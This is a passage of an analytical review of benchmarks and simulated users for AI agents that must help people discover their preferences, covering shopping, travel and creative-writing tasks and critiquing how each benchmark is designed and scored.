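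The ranking of agents may change less than their scores when the simulated user changes. In the ablation, Qwen3.5-9B came last with or without the update rule, and the other two agents had similar scores both times. Three agents are too few to establish that the order would hold for all fourteen, especially since the ablation used concrete openings and the main ranking used abstract ones.

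## Preferences that form only after the right question, example or explanation

Dai and colleagues use a language model to judge how much a shopper has learned from each turn, whereas Saracay and colleagues use a rule. In COPREF, their model of a user, every product feature has a type that determines what the agent must do before the shopper can form a preference about it. Sometimes a question is enough, but sometimes the agent has to show an example or explain what the feature means, so an agent that only asks questions can't find out everything.

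### Search, experience and credence features

The distinction between search, experience and credence goods comes from economics. *The Economics of Credence Goods* credits Phillip Nelson with the first two types, in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni with adding the third in 1973. Buyers can judge a search good before they buy it, but an experience good only by using it. With a credence good, such as a car repair, they may not know even afterwards whether they got what they needed, although the seller does.

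Saracay and colleagues apply these terms to single features, and they ask whether a shopper can form a preference, where the economists asked whether a buyer can judge quality:

- *Search feature*: the shopper already has a settled preference and can state it when asked.
- *Experience feature*: the shopper can't answer in the abstract, but forms a preference on seeing an example.
- *Credence feature*: the shopper needs an explanation of the feature before forming any preference.

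A feature's type can differ between shoppers. Fabric might be a search feature for someone who sews and a credence feature for someone who never reads labels.

The goal state at turn t is a set of features, S_t, which starts with a few search features. After each message from the agent, a language model picks out the questions, example items and explanations and works out which features they concern. If U_t is the set of features that the agent has addressed in a suitable way, then

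S_{t+1} = S_t ∪ U_t

Each new preference takes its value from the target item. Search features are the easiest to add, because examples and explanations can also bring them out. An example works only for features that the agent mentions when describing the item. The item doesn't need to match the target's value, so a round-necked dress can make the shopper realise that it wants a collar. An explanation must spend at least a paragraph on the feature and cover the target's value, so a paragraph about cotton and polyester won't create a fabric preference in a shopper whose target is viscose.

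### One dress, turn by turn

Saracay and colleagues publish a conversation in which GPT-5.2 helps a shopper whose target is a $33.88 black cotton dress from H&M with a frilled collar, puff sleeves and a gathered waist. At first, the shopper's only preferences are for an A-line dress without a hood or pockets. This run allowed ten turns, twice the benchmark's usual limit.

GPT-5.2 opens with eight questions. Occasion, pattern and colour are search features, so the shopper can answer that it wants something casual, plain and black. Price is an experience feature for this shopper, so it replies that it has no particular budget. Fabric is a credence feature, so the shopper asks the agent to explain the options. Neckline is also a search feature, but the program that reads the agent's questions misses it, so the shopper says it is open to any neckline.

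After the agent describes several fabrics, including cotton, the shopper can ask for cotton. GPT-5.2 keeps asking questions, some of them about pockets again, until it reaches its limit of twenty. It then searches the catalogue for the first time and shows the shopper six black A-line dresses with detailed descriptions. The shopper now realises that it wants a collar, a gathered waist, no stretch and a price under $40, and it objects to all six necklines. GPT-5.2 adds the collar and the waist to its next search, and the first of the three dresses it shows is the target.

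Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed with the same shopper. It asked about occasion, colour and budget and explained fabrics on request, but ended the conversation without showing any dresses. In its closing summary, it recorded "no strong preference" on the budget, although the shopper had said only that it wasn't sure yet.

The simulated shopper makes this mistake easy because, when it has no preference yet, its instructions allow it to answer either that it doesn't know or that it is "open to anything". These answers mean different things, and in Saracay and colleagues' own survey of 25 people, "I don't care" counted as a settled preference. An agent that stops asking about necklines after being told that any neckline will do has behaved reasonably.

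### Shoppers built from purchase histories

COSHOP, the benchmark based on COPREF, has 100 simulated shoppers for each of three catalogues: H&M clothes, films from MovieLens and books from Goodreads. Each shopper corresponds to a real customer or reviewer, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated at least four stars out of five.

To assign the types, Saracay and colleagues compare the person's history with the catalogue. For each feature, they take the target's value and calculate

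s = log₂(share of the catalogue with that value / share of the person's past items with that value)

A feature is a search feature if its score s is below −1, an experience feature if s is at least −1 but less than 1, and a credence feature if s is 1 or more. Suppose the target is black and 10% of the catalogue is black. If 40% of the person's past purchases were black, s is −2 and colour is a search feature. At 12%, s is about −0.3 and colour is an experience feature. At 4%, s is about 1.3 and colour is a credence feature. Colour is also a credence feature if the person has never bought anything black.

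The score measures habit, which is a rough guide to what people can say about what they want. By this measure, someone who had never bought a yellow dress would need to read a paragraph about colours before they could want one. And if more than half the catalogue shares a value, that value can never produce a search feature, because nobody can choose it more than twice as often as it occurs. This may be why "whether the film is a comedy" is an experience feature for 95 of the 100 film users, although most people could surely answer that question without seeing an example. The problem matters less if the user already knows the genre, which the researchers give as an example of something users know from the start.

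On average, an H&M shopper has about 6 search features, 21 or 22 experience features and 9 credence features. About five in six of these features need more than a question, although economists often use clothing as an example of a search good.

The shopper's opening request contains just enough search features to bring the target almost within reach of a catalogue search that returns 250 items. The researchers describe this cut-off in two ways: in the body of the paper they stop just before the target becomes findable, and in the appendix just after. Each test then has four stages:

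1. In the conversation, the agent has up to five turns, in which it may ask twenty questions and show ten different items.
2. In the research stage, it may look at up to 250 items before choosing five.
3. It writes a report describing those five.
4. The shopper picks one, using only the report and the preferences it has formed.

The researchers measure the outcome in three ways. State completeness is the share of the shopper's full set of preferences known by the end of the conversation. Agent recall is how often the target is among the five recommendations, and team accuracy is how often the shopper picks it. Team accuracy can't exceed agent recall, since the shopper can only choose from those five.

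### How much accuracy the conversation costs

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the shopper's full preferences at the start, its team accuracy averaged 94.3% across the three catalogues. With COPREF shoppers, it averaged about 28%. Saracay and colleagues also tested an intermediate condition, in which the shopper could answer a question about any feature, and accuracy averaged about 51%. So roughly 43 points of the loss came from having to collect preferences in a short conversation, even when a question was enough to reveal each one. The experience and credence features accounted for another 24.

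The clothes catalogue gives the clearest comparison, because all five agents did well there with full preferences.

| Team accuracy on clothes | Full preferences | Every feature answerable | COPREF shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 68% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% |

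GPT-5.2's 56% is the highest score on any of the catalogues with COPREF shoppers. For books, the best score was 20%.

Saracay and colleagues conclude that the agents can find items but fail because the shoppers learn too little. This is a fair reading for clothes, and for Sonnet on all three catalogues, but it is harder to accept for the other agents on films and books. When given full preferences, GPT-5.2 reached only 31% on films. GPT-4.1 mini reached 17%, far below its 46% in conversation, because in nearly half its runs on films and books it kept searching and never submitted an answer.

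Even on clothes, how much the shopper learned explains only part of the difference between agents. Conversations with gpt-oss-120b brought out 48% of the shopper's preferences and those with GPT-5.2 brought out 46%, but GPT-5.2 had more than twice the team accuracy. GPT-5.2 also typically looked at about 190 items across the three catalogues, compared with about 52 for gpt-oss-120b.

The highest completeness was 54%, by GPT-4.1 mini on clothes. An agent could not have reached 100%, because the simulator is supposed to reveal no more than five features per turn. A typical clothes shopper starts with about 4 of 37 preferences and can gain at most 25 in five turns, which gives a ceiling of roughly 79%. (In the dress conversation, one turn added six features, so the program doesn't seem to enforce the limit strictly.)

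### Few explanations and thin examples

The agents' instructions described the three situations a shopper could be in and when to ask, show or explain. All five agents asked questions and showed items, but the median number of explanations was zero for each. Saracay and colleagues' claim that, as a result, no model unlocked any credence features is too strong, since both agents in the dress example unlocked the preference for cotton by explaining fabrics. But they did so because the shopper asked them to. The agents evidently can explain, but they rarely do it on their own initiative.

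The agents also wasted many of their examples. In 47% of its conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed items that didn't exist. In 35% of its conversations, GPT-4.1 mini answered a request for more detail about an item by repeating features it had already mentioned. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something the shopper had already said clearly, and it stopped after two turns in 37% of its conversations.

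To see how much fuller examples would help, the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of items with automatic ones that listed every catalogue feature. GPT-4.1 mini's average completeness rose from 44% to 61%, and its team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. For gpt-oss-120b, team accuracy rose from 19% to about 30%. This is good evidence that the content of an example matters, because the agents stayed the same. The result is less useful as advice for a real shop. An H&M item can have up to 77 listed features, and a person shown ten such lists would probably skip most of them, while the simulated shopper reads everything.

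Giving agents the person's purchase history didn't help, even though that history determined which features were search features, so an agent could in principle have used it to work out what to ask about. The researchers describe the effect as minimal, but team accuracy fell for both models on all three catalogues. With GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 46% to 24% on films.

### Checking work without being an expert

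Saracay and colleagues link team accuracy to research on oversight by non-experts, often called scalable oversight. A shopper who has never thought about fabric can't notice when a recommended item is in the wrong fabric. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target item among its five recommendations 65% of the time, and the shopper chose it 56% of the time. So when the target was on the list, the shopper still picked a different item about one time in seven.

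The agent's report may have left out or misstated things that mattered, or the shopper may not have known what to look for. To separate these two causes, the researchers repeated only the last stage. They first replaced the agent's report with complete and accurate descriptions. Accuracy rose markedly for gpt-oss-120b, so its reports had been part of the problem, but only slightly for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers then also gave the shopper its full set of preferences, which closed most of the remaining gap. For most of the agents, then, the main problem was that the shopper didn't know what to look for.

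The researchers also report that a fully informed shopper chose better than the agent, in that it picked the target more often than the agent had ranked the target first. The design nearly guarantees this result. A shopper with a complete description of the target and of all five items only has to find the match, which it will do nearly every time the target is on the list, and the target is on the list at least as often as it is ranked first. The result is therefore little evidence about whether an informed human would be a better judge than an AI system.

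The larger loss happens earlier, when the target product never reaches the list. The shopper's ignorance contributes to this loss too, because the agent is searching from an incomplete request. A supervisor who doesn't understand a task may therefore give poor instructions and then fail to notice the poor result. An agent that teaches its user can help with both problems.

The teaching in COSHOP is safer than in real life, however. *The Economics of Credence Goods* describes how expert sellers can use what they know to cheat buyers. A COPREF shopper will want the target's fabric even if the agent praises a more expensive one. The agent can mislead the shopper only about the items in the report.

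### Preferences the user discovers or has to give up

The benchmark *ACCORD* (2026) has less detailed rules about how users learn and a wider range of preferences, including some that the user must give up. Its 100 shopping tasks are set in a simulated store with over a million products, and its 100 travel tasks extend those of *UserBench*. In one shopping task, the user wants a dairy-free, gluten-free protein powder for no more than $45. The user's other preferences illustrate how the four kinds work.

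| Kind | Example | When the user reveals it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecified | Dairy-free | When the agent asks about it | 1 if met, otherwise 0 |
| Soft underspecified | No genetically modified ingredients | When asked, but admits to being flexible only if the agent reports difficulty | 1 if met, otherwise a partial score (here 0.4) |
| Unachievable | Strawberry, or failing that vanilla | Mentions vanilla only after the agent reports that strawberry is unavailable | 1 if the fallback is met |
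| Triggered | A pack of 19 servings | Only after the agent mentions that size | 1 if met, otherwise 0 |

The outcome score is the average of the scores for all the preferences, provided the agent buys the right kind of product. Suppose the agent buys a vanilla powder for $40 that is free of dairy and gluten, contains genetically modified ingredients and comes in a pack of 30 servings. The purchase scores 1 each for dairy, gluten, flavour and budget, 0.4 for the ingredients and 0 for the size. The total is 4.4 out of 6, which gives an outcome score of 0.73. For travel, the researchers average the scores of the separate bookings.

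Hard and soft preferences involve disclosure, because the user holds them from the start. A triggered preference involves discovery, and an unachievable one involves revision to a preference the designer has already written.

Triggered preferences are harder to bring out than COPREF's experience features. A COPREF shopper can discover that it wants a collar by seeing a round neck, but a user with a triggered preference reveals it only if the agent names the exact value. If the agent asks about pack sizes in general, or mentions a pack of 30, the user deflects. Some examples are also unconvincing: few people would start wanting exactly 19 servings after hearing that such a pack exists. One of the travel users has a triggered preference against flying with United, Alaska or American Airlines, which a real traveller would presumably know before booking.

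For the travel tasks, the researchers made it difficult to satisfy the fallback for an unachievable preference by luck. They added a decoy that meets all the user's other requirements but fails the fallback, so an agent that never discusses the problem may well book the decoy. The shopping tasks have no such decoy, and the fallback is the value that the original target product had. An agent that can't find strawberry and buys vanilla without asking therefore gets the same score as one that consulted the user.

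### Results by kind of preference

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall of the five models that *ACCORD* tests, but it satisfied every preference in at most 29% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. The next table gives the average scores by kind for tasks that the agents completed with an ordinary prompt, which tells them to write a short rationale before each action.

| Kind | Shopping: range over five models | Shopping: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Travel: range over five models | Travel: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
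|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecified | 0.71–0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66–0.88 | 0.88 |
| Soft underspecified | 0.87–0.93 | 0.93 | 0.78–0.95 | 0.93 |
| Unachievable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.82 | 0.42–0.61 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.23 | 0.38–0.66 | 0.65 |

Triggered preferences are clearly the hardest in shopping. The researchers claim the same for travel, but their figures don't support it. In travel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 scored almost the same on both. Only Llama 3.1 70B did noticeably worse on triggered preferences.

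The shopping result also rests on only about 35 triggered preferences (0.35 per task), so a single one changes the score by roughly 0.03. The scores are low partly because the simulated user failed to reveal a triggered preference in about a fifth of the relevant checks, even though a second language-model call reviews its replies for consistency.

Agents may score high on hard and soft preferences without being good at asking about them. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.71 on hard preferences in shopping, though it never sent the user a message in at least half of the tasks it completed. Many of these preferences must be for features that a sensible product would have anyway. The triggered preferences in shopping are deliberately niche options that an agent is unlikely to choose by accident. Some of the difference in scores between triggered preferences and the others therefore reflects how easy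 they are to guess.

In the travel tasks, each booking has only about 14 options, one of which satisfies every preference. An agent that finds this option through the user's other preferences also satisfies the triggered one without ever mentioning it, which would explain why those scores are so much higher than in shopping. The soft scores also overstate how many preferences were satisfied, because a missed soft preference in the travel tasks still earns between 0.3 and 0.7. If a miss earns 0.5 on average, GPT-4.1's score of 0.78 means that it satisfied only about 56% of soft preferences, compared with 72% of hard ones.

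### Prompting agents to notice uncertainty

The researchers also tried a prompt that makes the agent consider its uncertainty before every step. If the agent is unsure about a preference that matters to its next decision, it must write to the user. Otherwise, it must act in the store or booking system without writing to the user on that turn.

The weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns. Llama 3.1 70B's completion rate on travel fell from 96% to 23%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 100% to 57%. For the GPT and Claude models, the overall task score, which counts unfinished tasks as zero, changed by less than 0.03.

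The researchers say the prompt mostly failed because it didn't change what the agents did. This explanation fits GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sent the user 7.5 messages per travel task instead of 4.5, yet improved its score only from 0.810 to 0.816.

A simpler reason this prompt was unlikely to help with triggered preferences is that it forbids the agent to write to the user unless it first declares that it is uncertain. An agent looking at running shoes may be confident that it knows what the user wants, because the user has never heard of carbon-fibre plates and so hasn't mentioned them. Telling the user that one of the shoes has such a plate would be useful, but under this prompt a confident agent can't do so. A better test would let the agent volunteer information, though COSHOP's agents were allowed to do that and still offered hardly any explanations.

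### One target, and preferences that only accumulate

Both benchmarks assume that the user has a target from the beginning, even if the user knows little of it. In COSHOP, the target is something a person really bought or liked, which is better than a preference invented by a language model. But people don't want every feature of the things they buy. The black dress isn't sustainable, so the benchmark lists "not sustainable" among the shopper's credence preferences. Under COPREF's rule, an agent that explains sustainable clothing well could lead this shopper to want a dress that isn't sustainable. A real customer might have bought the dress despite its being unsustainable, or without thinking about sustainability at all.

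Saracay and colleagues count only one exact item as correct, as Dai and colleagues do in their shopping tasks, but they also calculate a score from 0 to 100 that gives credit for resembling the target. With GPT-5.2, the clothes that shoppers chose averaged about 92. The target itself made up 56% of those choices, so the wrong choices must have averaged about 81. A baseline that picked at random from the search results for the opening request scored 68. Some of the shoppers who chose a wrong item might still have been content with it.

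A COPREF shopper also only gains preferences, and never forgets or revises them, whatever it learns later. This simplifies scoring, because state completeness can only rise and the order in which the agent covers the features doesn't affect what the shopper finally wants. But it also means that information can't do any harm, so apart from the limits on turns, questions and items, an agent has no reason to be brief or to avoid confusing the shopper. For example, a COPREF shopper whose target is linen will still want it after learning how badly it creases, which may well put off a real shopper.

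The simulated user in *ACCORD* can at least give up its first choice, but only when the agent reports that this choice is unavailable. It then always accepts the fallback in its script, such as vanilla instead of strawberry. A real customer might decide that vanilla isn't worth $45, or try another shop.

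## Preferences discovered by reacting to drafts

The shoppers in COSHOP can learn what they want from existing products. Someone who asks for a story or a drawing has no catalogue, so the agent has to make the examples. Kim and colleagues built their simulated user for this situation. Even a draft that only comes close to matching one of the user's preferences can help reveal it.

### Problems and solutions that develop together

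The idea comes from research on designers and writers. In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours to design a litter system for a new Dutch train while thinking aloud. All nine interpreted the assignment differently, and they kept adjusting it as they worked. One considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. This led him to ask about the train's toilets, and he was shocked to learn that they emptied through holes onto the rails, so he made changing them a new goal.

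Dorst and Cross describe this as a co-evolution of problem and solution. Part of the problem suggests a rough solution, and working on that solution changes how the designer sees the problem. They also draw on Donald Schön's theory of design, which gives surprise the central role because it leads the designer to reframe the problem. For writing, Kim and colleagues cite a 1981 theory by Linda Flower and John Hayes, in which people "create a hierarchical network of goals", and they structure their simulated user's goal in the same way. However, according to the review *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, researchers use "co-evolution" for several distinct concepts and have rarely examined it critically.

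One goal in the train study was discovered rather than constructed, because whoever prepared the designers' information could have predicted it. The designers could read that newspapers made up 40% of the litter, that the cleaners disliked collecting them, and that the railway was considering recycling. All nine designers thought of collecting newspapers separately, as had all 21 students in an earlier study, and each of the nine reported the idea as original. The designs that followed were harder to predict. Some designers added a newspaper holder to the bin, and another put a rack on the end wall of each compartment.

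These designers were developing their own ideas, whereas the user of an AI agent reacts to someone else's. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* studied a slightly closer case, design teams, and found regular co-evolution, often started by the team leader. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) studied people using generated interfaces with marks that signalled uncertainty or proposed alternatives. Participants attributed 63% of 169 preferences to seeing a mark and the rest to what was already on their minds. They generally preferred marks that proposed an alternative. People may misremember where a preference came from, but the result fits the idea that concrete options help people discover their preferences.

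### Building a tree from a finished work

Kim and colleagues start with a finished work, such as a story from a Reddit writing forum, a news article or a drawing in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists the specific requirements that the work meets, leaving out any that follow from its type, such as a haiku having three lines. It then makes the requirements vaguer in several steps, turning "tabby cat" into "cat" and then "pet", and arranges all the versions into trees with the broadest at the roots. One tree may concern the subject and another the tone. On average, a work yields five or six trees with about 27 requirements in total. The user's opening request mentions only some of the roots.

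To check the trees, 38 crowdworkers rated 314 links between a wish and the wish below it, which is meant to be more specific. They judged that the two wishes concerned the same aspect of the work in 85.7% of the links, and that the lower wish was meaningfully more specific in 85.1% of those, so about 73% of the links passed both tests. Kim and colleagues argue that the faulty links affect all agents alike. That is reasonable for comparing agents, but some of these links make the user learn two unrelated things in an arbitrary order. In one article's tree, for example, "includes additional information" leads to "concludes with recent news item".

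### How a draft changes the goal state

A wish can be undiscovered, emerging or discovered. The user can state a discovered wish outright, but can only hint at an emerging one ("maybe a smaller animal?"). A wish also becomes available only after the user has discovered its parent, the broader wish directly above it. If I_t is the set of wishes discovered by turn t, the available ones are

R(I_t) = {v : parent(v) is in I_t, and v is not}

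and the goal state changes by

I_{t+1} = I_t ∪ {v in R(I_t) : the agent's response engages v}

Gemini 3 Flash judges whether a response engages a wish, either with a draft that satisfies it or with a question that asks about it directly. After each match it checks the wishes below, so a good draft can open several levels of a branch in one turn, although the formula allows only one. It considers one tree at a time, on the theory that people attend to one aspect of a task before moving to the next. A draft in exactly the right tone therefore doesn't help the simulated user discover the tone while it is still working out the subject.

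A near miss can also bring the user closer to realising what it wants, such as when the wish is for a cat and the draft has a dog. The program draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each wish, and each near miss adds 0.25 to the response's total. If the total exceeds the threshold, the wish advances by one state and the threshold returns to its starting value. Otherwise, the program subtracts the total from the threshold, which makes the next near miss more likely to advance the wish.

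If an agent offers one near miss per turn, a wish takes one to four turns to advance a state, or 2.5 on average. Going from undiscovered to discovered therefore takes five turns on average, and the test conversations last only five turns. An agent that puts four near misses into one message is certain to advance the wish by one state, so this rule favours agents that offer several options at once.

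The language model writes the user's reply from a separate prompt, which lists the wishes that the agent has already satisfied. The prompt also lists any discovered wishes that remain unsatisfied or, if there are none, the emerging ones. If there are no emerging wishes either, it lists the undiscovered ones, about which the user may express vague dissatisfaction without suggesting a direction. The prompt therefore sometimes contains a wish that the model mustn't reveal, and only the instructions prevent a leak. In *COMPASS*, by contrast, hidden constraints never enter the prompt.

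### One tree over three turns

Suppose the user has asked for a poem about an animal. In the tree, "a pet" is below "an animal", and "a cat" and "indoors" are below "a pet". The thresholds are 0.6 for "a pet" and 0.4 for "a cat".

| Turn | Agent's message | A pet | Indoors | A cat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What kind of animal would you like?" (10 tokens) | Undiscovered | Undiscovered | Undiscovered | 0 |
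| 2 | Three openings, about a wolf, a dolphin and an eagle (450 tokens) | Emerging | Undiscovered | Undiscovered | −0.20 |
| 3 | A poem about a dog asleep by the kitchen stove (300 tokens) | Discovered | Discovered | Undiscovered | 1.95 |

The question on turn 1 names no option, so the user can't answer it. The three wild animals on turn 2 are near misses for "a pet" and contribute 0.75, which exceeds 0.6, so the user can now ask for something tamer. On turn 3, the dog satisfies "a pet" and the stove satisfies "indoors". For "a cat", the dog contributes only 0.25, which lowers the threshold to 0.15. The user might now reply that it likes the setting but the animal still isn't quite right.

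That last reply is odd for someone who doesn't yet want a cat. A real person might have been pleased with the dog, but the simulated user stays dissatisfied until every part of the tree is satisfied.

The reward on each turn is the number of newly discovered wishes minus a penalty for long responses:

reward = |I_{t+1}| − |I_t| − min(0.001 × tokens over 250, 1)

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. The penalty never exceeds 1, so even a very long response is worth writing if it brings out more than one wish. But the reward depends only on the current turn, so the agent lost 0.2 for the three openings, even though they produced the hint that led to the dog.

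The simulated user also keeps every preference it discovers. Kim and colleagues defend this simplification by citing their trial with 75 people, in which they found a genuine reversal in only four conversations.

### What the trained models did better

To create training data, Kim and colleagues had two models respond to the simulated user at every turn. GPT-4o mini had no special prompt, while GPT-4.1 had one that encouraged exploration. The conversation continued from the response with the higher reward.

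They then trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Supervised fine-tuning used only the chosen responses, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the models to favour the better response in each pair. Some versions received both, and they then also trained one version of Qwen in conversation with the simulated user, using a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO.

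The baselines were the untrained models, the same models with a prompt about helping users discover what they want, and a Llama model from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) that had been trained to ask clarifying questions. The test used 100 works of each kind, with three conversations per work. The discovery score measures how many wishes the user discovered. For the satisfaction score, the agent produces a final version after the last turn, and GPT-5.1 judges how many of the most specific wishes that version satisfies. The table gives discovery first and satisfaction second, both out of 100.

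| Agent | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 32.5 |
| Llama, prompted | 37.7 / 26.4 | 43.6 / 33.5 | 40.0 / 30.9 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 / 28.0 | 45.8 / 33.7 | 43.0 / 29.9 |
| Llama, fine-tuning and DPO | 42.4 / 28.4 | 49.0 / 35.9 | 51.6 / 37.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 / 30.4 | 40.7 / 33.7 | 47.0 / 32.0 |
| Qwen, prompted | 39.0 / 30.8 | 41.3 / 33.8 | 47.0 / 35.6 |
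| Qwen, fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO | 45.2 / 33.7 | 48.2 / 35.5 | 48.7 / 38.6 |

Training improved discovery in most cases, but Llama gained nothing on articles. Kim and colleagues suggest that news articles share conventions that the agent has to get right first, and that the trained model varied these too. Helping the user discover wishes also didn't guarantee a better result. On stories, the Llama version in the table brought out more wishes than the untrained model but satisfied fewer of the specific ones.

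The prompt helped Qwen on stories but hurt Llama on every task. Prompted Qwen offered concrete options, while prompted Llama mainly asked clarifying questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. CollabLLM had the same problem as Llama. Under the simulator's rules, open questions can't reveal preferences the user hasn't discovered yet, so the scores partly measure how well an agent's behavior fits those rules.

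The balance between exploring and refining also mattered. An agent explores when it asks questions or offers several options, and refines when it works on a single draft. On stories, untrained Qwen refined in every turn of 91% of three-turn sequences, and its discovery score was 35.2. After supervised fine-tuning alone, it explored in every turn of 43% of them and scored 34.9. The version trained with GRPO had the most even mixture and scored higher, at 45.2. A mixture makes sense when the user's wishes form a tree, because options help the user find a wish, but the agent then has to build on that wish to reach the ones below it.

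In one conversation, the user wanted a story about a corporate fugitive who turns out to be the chief executive, and was vaguely unhappy with the setting and technology in the first draft. Untrained Qwen kept revising minor details. The trained model offered three different versions, and by reacting to them the user discovered that it wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology. The model then combined the two in its next draft.

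A language-model judge also rated how interactive the agents were. On stories, the version of Qwen with only supervised fine-tuning got the highest rating of any Qwen version, 90.4 out of 100, but had the lowest discovery score. The judge evidently rated constant questions and options as good collaboration even when the user was learning little from them.

Kim and colleagues also report shorter conversations, meaning that the agent wrote less, since every test conversation had five turns. On stories, Llama wrote about 1,710 tokens per conversation after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 3,090 before, and still discovered more. The 40% reduction for Qwen on drawings is less convincing because it compares a trained version, which wrote 2,360 tokens, with the untrained model, which wrote 3,960. The prompted model wrote only 2,830 tokens with the same discovery score as the untrained one,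 and compared with the prompted model, the reduction would be about 17%.

Some of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar work. Kim and colleagues tested the story-trained Llama versions on 50 other works, including travel plans, research abstracts and website components. The version trained only with DPO scored 54.6 for discovery, compared with 48.8 for the prompted model. The version trained only with supervised fine-tuning scored 35.0, well below the untrained model's 47.8.

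### A score that depends on the other models

A discovery score of 45 doesn't mean that the user discovered 45% of its wishes. For each work, Kim and colleagues leave out the wishes that every tested model brought out, because they were too easy, and those that no model brought out, because they may have been unreachable in five turns:

score = (found by this agent − found by every model) / (found by at least one model − found by every model)

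They then average the scores over all the works. A wish that is still emerging at the end counts as half.

Suppose the models together find 8 different wishes, including 2 that every model finds. An agent that brings out 5 wishes, including those 2, scores (5 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.5. If a stronger model is added that finds all 8 and another 2, the agent's score falls to (5 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.375, even though its conversation hasn't changed. Adding a weak model to the original group can instead raise the score. If the weak model misses one of the 2 wishes that all the others found, the agent's score becomes (5 − 1) / (8 − 1), or about 0.57.

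The score is therefore meaningful only within one group of models. Even the order of two agents could change when a third is added, because the addition may change the denominator a lot for some works and not at all for others. On articles, untrained Qwen scored 40.7 in the main results but 34.1 in a smaller experiment with fewer models. Differences between the runs may have contributed, but the formula alone could produce such a gap. Dividing the number of discovered wishes by the total number in the tree would have given lower scores, but they would have been easier to compare with later work.

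That smaller experiment removed the length penalty to test its contribution. Qwen's average discovery score rose from 46.6 to 48.7 and its conversations grew by only 62 tokens, so most of the training's effect came from the reward for discovery.

### Altered simulators

To check that the trained Llama model hadn't just learned the habits of one simulated user, Kim and colleagues tested it with four altered versions of that user. Two used different language models (GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), one let the user consider all its trees at once, and one raised the effect of a near miss from 0.25 to 0.75.

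The trained model came first every time. Its average lead over the best baseline was about 3.5 points with the original user and ranged from 2.8 to 4.4 with the altered ones. Kim and colleagues report a lead of 3.4 with the stronger near misses, but the correct figure is 2.9. They seem to have subtracted the untrained model's score of 50.3 instead of the prompted model's higher score of 50.8.

The baselines changed order in that version. Prompted Llama came second, after coming last with the original user at 40.5. The designers guessed how much a near miss teaches the user, and that guess affects which untrained approach looks better. None of the changes altered the trees or the rule that a parent comes first, so the test supports the training method within this family of simulators but doesn't check the more basic assumptions.

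A stronger check used the simulated user designed by Wu and colleagues, which knows its whole goal from the start. Over 50 documents, the trained model's final text was closest to the target, scoring 0.274 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping text, compared with 0.239 for untrained Llama and 0.214 for CollabLLM. Learning to offer options apparently did not hurt the model's performance with a user who could have answered questions. CollabLLM did worse than untrained Llama even with its own kind of simulated user, which is surprising because Wu and colleagues report an improvement in their tests.

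### Users who compare drafts with an answer they already have

Many other simulated users comment on drafts without learning anything about what they want. The one in *CollabLLM* receives a complete goal document and is told to begin with vague or incomplete demands "to minimize your effort". Before each reply, the language model playing the user compares the agent's current answer with the goal document. Wu and colleagues say that this imitates users with evolving needs, but only how much the user has disclosed changes. The prompt also asks for occasional mistakes, such as writing 2099 for 2009. If the user later corrects the date, the correction will look like a change of goal in the transcript, although the goal document had the right year all along.

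Wu and colleagues look further ahead than Kim and colleagues when rewarding a response. They simulate the next two turns three times and reward what happens, including how close the result comes to the goal. A question that only helps later can therefore earn credit, unlike the three animal openings. Across documents, code and mathematics, they report task performance 18.5% better on average than the prompted model's. The absolute gain was about 2 to 4 points per task.

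*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ColBench, which has two kinds of task. In the programming tasks, the simulated user sees a reference function of up to 50 lines and answers the agent's questions about it. Ten hidden tests then check the agent's code. In the web-design tasks, the agent has up to ten turns and can submit a page on each one. A model that can read images compares the page with a reference page and describes the differences.

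Like Kim and colleagues' user, ColBench's web-design user reacts to drafts, but it can already see the reference page. Even a bad draft therefore gets a useful correction, whereas Kim and colleagues' user may learn nothing from a draft that is far from its wishes. ColBench's hidden information "remains unchanged during the episode", and the final score measures how similar the agent's page is to the reference. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the product, and say they chose a clear reference to make the simulation reliable. The choice also made it practical to generate over 10,000 tasks for training.

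In *FronTalk* (2026) and *SWE-DIVE* (2026), the agent's work affects what the user says next but doesn't change the user's goal. The user in *FronTalk* gives written or visual instructions about the web page the agent has built so far. Human checkers measured how faithfully 114 of these instructions conveyed the intended requirements, which only makes sense if the requirements existed beforehand. *SWE-DIVE* turns existing programming benchmarks into conversations, and its user chooses the next requirement based on the agent's progress. Two agents may therefore receive the requirements in different orders but end up with the same task.

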